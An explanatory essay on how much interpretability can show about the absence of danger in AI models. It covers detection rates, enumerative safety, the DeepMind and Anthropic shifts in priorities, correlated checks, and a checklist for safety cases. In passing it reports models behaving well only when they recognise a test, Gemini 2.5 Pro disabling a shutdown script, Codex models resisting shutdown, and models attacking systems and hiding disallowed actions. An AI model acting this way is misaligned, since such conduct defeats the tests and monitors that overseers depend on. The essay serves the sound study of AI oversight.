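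Coverage doesn't translate directly into a detection rate. In the earlier illustration with a billion quanta, explaining the million most used covered 83% of use but only 0.1% of the quanta. If the dangerous mechanism is equally likely to be any of the billion, the search has at most a 0.1% chance of finding it, and finding nothing barely changes the 10% probability. If the danger lies in shared mechanisms, coverage by use may be the better guide, and finding nothing could lower the probability to about 2%. The 2% figure assumes an analyst who saw the mechanism would recognise it as dangerous.

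Researchers can estimate $d$ by running the search on models with known problems. If they plant 20 problems and find all 20, they can be 95% confident that the detection rate for problems of that kind is at least 86%, since a lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For a search that finds nothing to lower the probability of a problem from 10% to 0.1%, the detection rate must be about 99.1%. Establishing that rate with the same confidence would require a perfect score on about 330 planted problems, and the result wouldn't carry over to problems of a different kind.

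A clean test result can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes an example from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but mainly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. That direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, which would make the 8% too high. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but consider it important to rule out. Either way, the original tests probably had a detection rate close to zero for a model that recognises it is being tested.

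### Ruling out danger by listing every feature

The ambitious goal in interpretability is to push the detection rate close to 1. *Interpretability*, a 2021 topic prompt that Chris Olah wrote for a funder's request for proposals, distinguished known safety problems from unknown ones. Olah, one of the field's founders, wanted researchers to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch problems nobody had anticipated. His *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described what might become possible once researchers had overcome superposition. With a list of every feature, an auditor could in principle go through it and rule out the dangerous ones. Researchers call this strategy enumerative safety.

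*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) criticizes enumerative safety in particular. The strategy needs more than a complete list of features, because the danger often depends on how features combine. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million latents, which form about 450 trillion pairs. An auditor who had labelled every latent correctly would still have to know which combinations the network uses and for what. Current dictionaries also don't provide a complete list.

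Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were false. Gao also argues that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future systems may look very different from today's.

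Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible. Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding that researchers can think of, so the field has to use weaker ones. He sees this as room for measurable progress. He points out that circuits in weight-sparse models now need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect-object task, which took over two dozen whole attention heads in GPT-2. But he says randomly chosen neurons in those models are generally much less interpretable than the ones in the published circuits. The next goal he proposes is an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018.

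Cammarata is more optimistic about large models. He wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits, with AI agents running the experiments, instead of hypothesising a list of features and trying to extract them all. Failing to find something this way still wouldn't show that it was absent until someone had also explained the connections.

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that answering any question about a network perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which means accounting for all its detail. The commenter thinks this is unattainable, and doubts that informal arguments can get close in practice, because networks repair themselves when researchers remove a component. If that is right, even a very successful ambitious programme would end with a high detection rate rather than a proof.

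### Judging tools by concrete tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda had already told the podcaster Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, finds a task on today's models that can stand in for that problem (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first.

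Its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was a large part of the reason. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower error, but couldn't tell what a lower but nonzero error meant for the tool's usefulness. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. SAEs were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, though, the best tool was a single direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts.

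They also think a network has some legible structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, along with a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics. In their view, the field has had its successes with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. They are willing to ignore the tail, or just bound its effects, and accept an incomplete understanding. This is partly because they consider it plausible that AI as capable as people will arrive within two to five years. They don't want ambitious work to stop, but they see it as one bet among several.

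One of their investigations used no tools for examining the model's internals. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This is good evidence about the behaviour in this setting, but it doesn't generalise far, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

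### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote full decomposition, has moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

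Jack Lindsey's other reasons concern how models now behave. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems than it used to. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone needs to find out why.

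Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. They can support the claim that something suspicious happened on a given occasion, but their failing to find anything suspicious is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Both companies changed course within about a year, which is some evidence that complete explanations are out of reach for now. However, the two companies didn't reach this view independently. The DeepMind essay uses the work of Lindsey's team as its leading example, and Lindsey commented on a draft.

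### Whether imperfect checks add up

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that it can't show that misbehaviour is absent. A method that uncovers misbehaviour in 8% of cases gives no upper bound on how much it missed. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* adds that the approach doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic saw the approach as another step away from trying to solve alignment, though a more principled one than most.

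A commenter on Gao's essay raises another objection. If developers use a tool's readings to decide which models to train further or release, they favour models whose problems the tool can't detect. The commenter expects deeper understanding to remain more reliable under this selection, because it lets developers correct the cause of a problem instead of removing the signal that revealed it.

Defenders can answer that no existing method can prove that something is absent, so this isn't a reason to prefer the ambitious approach today. Nanda and colleagues say they no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous. They think all methods have flaws and that rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and combining several kinds of evidence.

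Several clean results are weaker evidence of safety when the checks tend to miss the same mechanisms. Suppose the prior is again 10%, and four checks each catch half of all dangerous mechanisms, with no false alarms. If their misses are independent, all four miss a dangerous mechanism one time in 16, and four clean results lower the probability that one is present to 0.7%. Now suppose that a fifth of dangerous mechanisms are undetectable by all four checks, and that each check independently catches half of the rest. Four clean results then lower the probability only to 2.7%, and more checks with the same blind spot could not lower it below 2.2%.

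The best argument for using interpretability even at low coverage is that its blind spots should differ from those of behavioural tests. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, text translated from the model's activations showed signs in more than 5% of cases that the model suspected a test. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned this suspicion. But the same tool found such signs in 4% of cases of ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

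Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence in this way. It concludes that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of these particular models, and an alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the four being at least partly independent. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment and probably also the lessons from earlier models.

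The report also defines misalignment in a way that makes its absence hard to verify. As quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the definition covers any computation that could influence the output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would object to, even if it is never observable. It adds that such understanding might require tools that don't exist yet.

### Reading a safety case

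A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on interpretability, a reader should check the following:

- Whether it claims that a problem is present, absent or merely unlikely, and under which conditions. Anthropic's report rates pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, but for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts it claims just that the expected harm is low.
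- Which coverage it reports (by number of mechanisms, by frequency of use or by effect on behaviour) and on what inputs.
- What the remainder contains. The case should show whether error nodes block the paths behind the behaviour in question, and what happens to that behaviour when researchers remove the unexplained part.
- How the search did on known positives, with the number of planted problems, the misses and the false alarms. The planted problems should resemble the feared one. In January 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether its audits catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and a covert saboteur would presumably be harder to catch.
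- What the searchers had to work with. In the exercise where auditors looked for a model's hidden aim, their data included some of the incriminating training documents. Nanda and colleagues note that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search, and they doubt that this would work on a real case.
- Whether the test covered the whole system. Three days after publishing Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it.
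- Which checks could fail for the same reason, and whether anyone has measured how often they do.
- Whether the developer trained the model, or chose between versions of it, using the same tool that now gives it a clean result.
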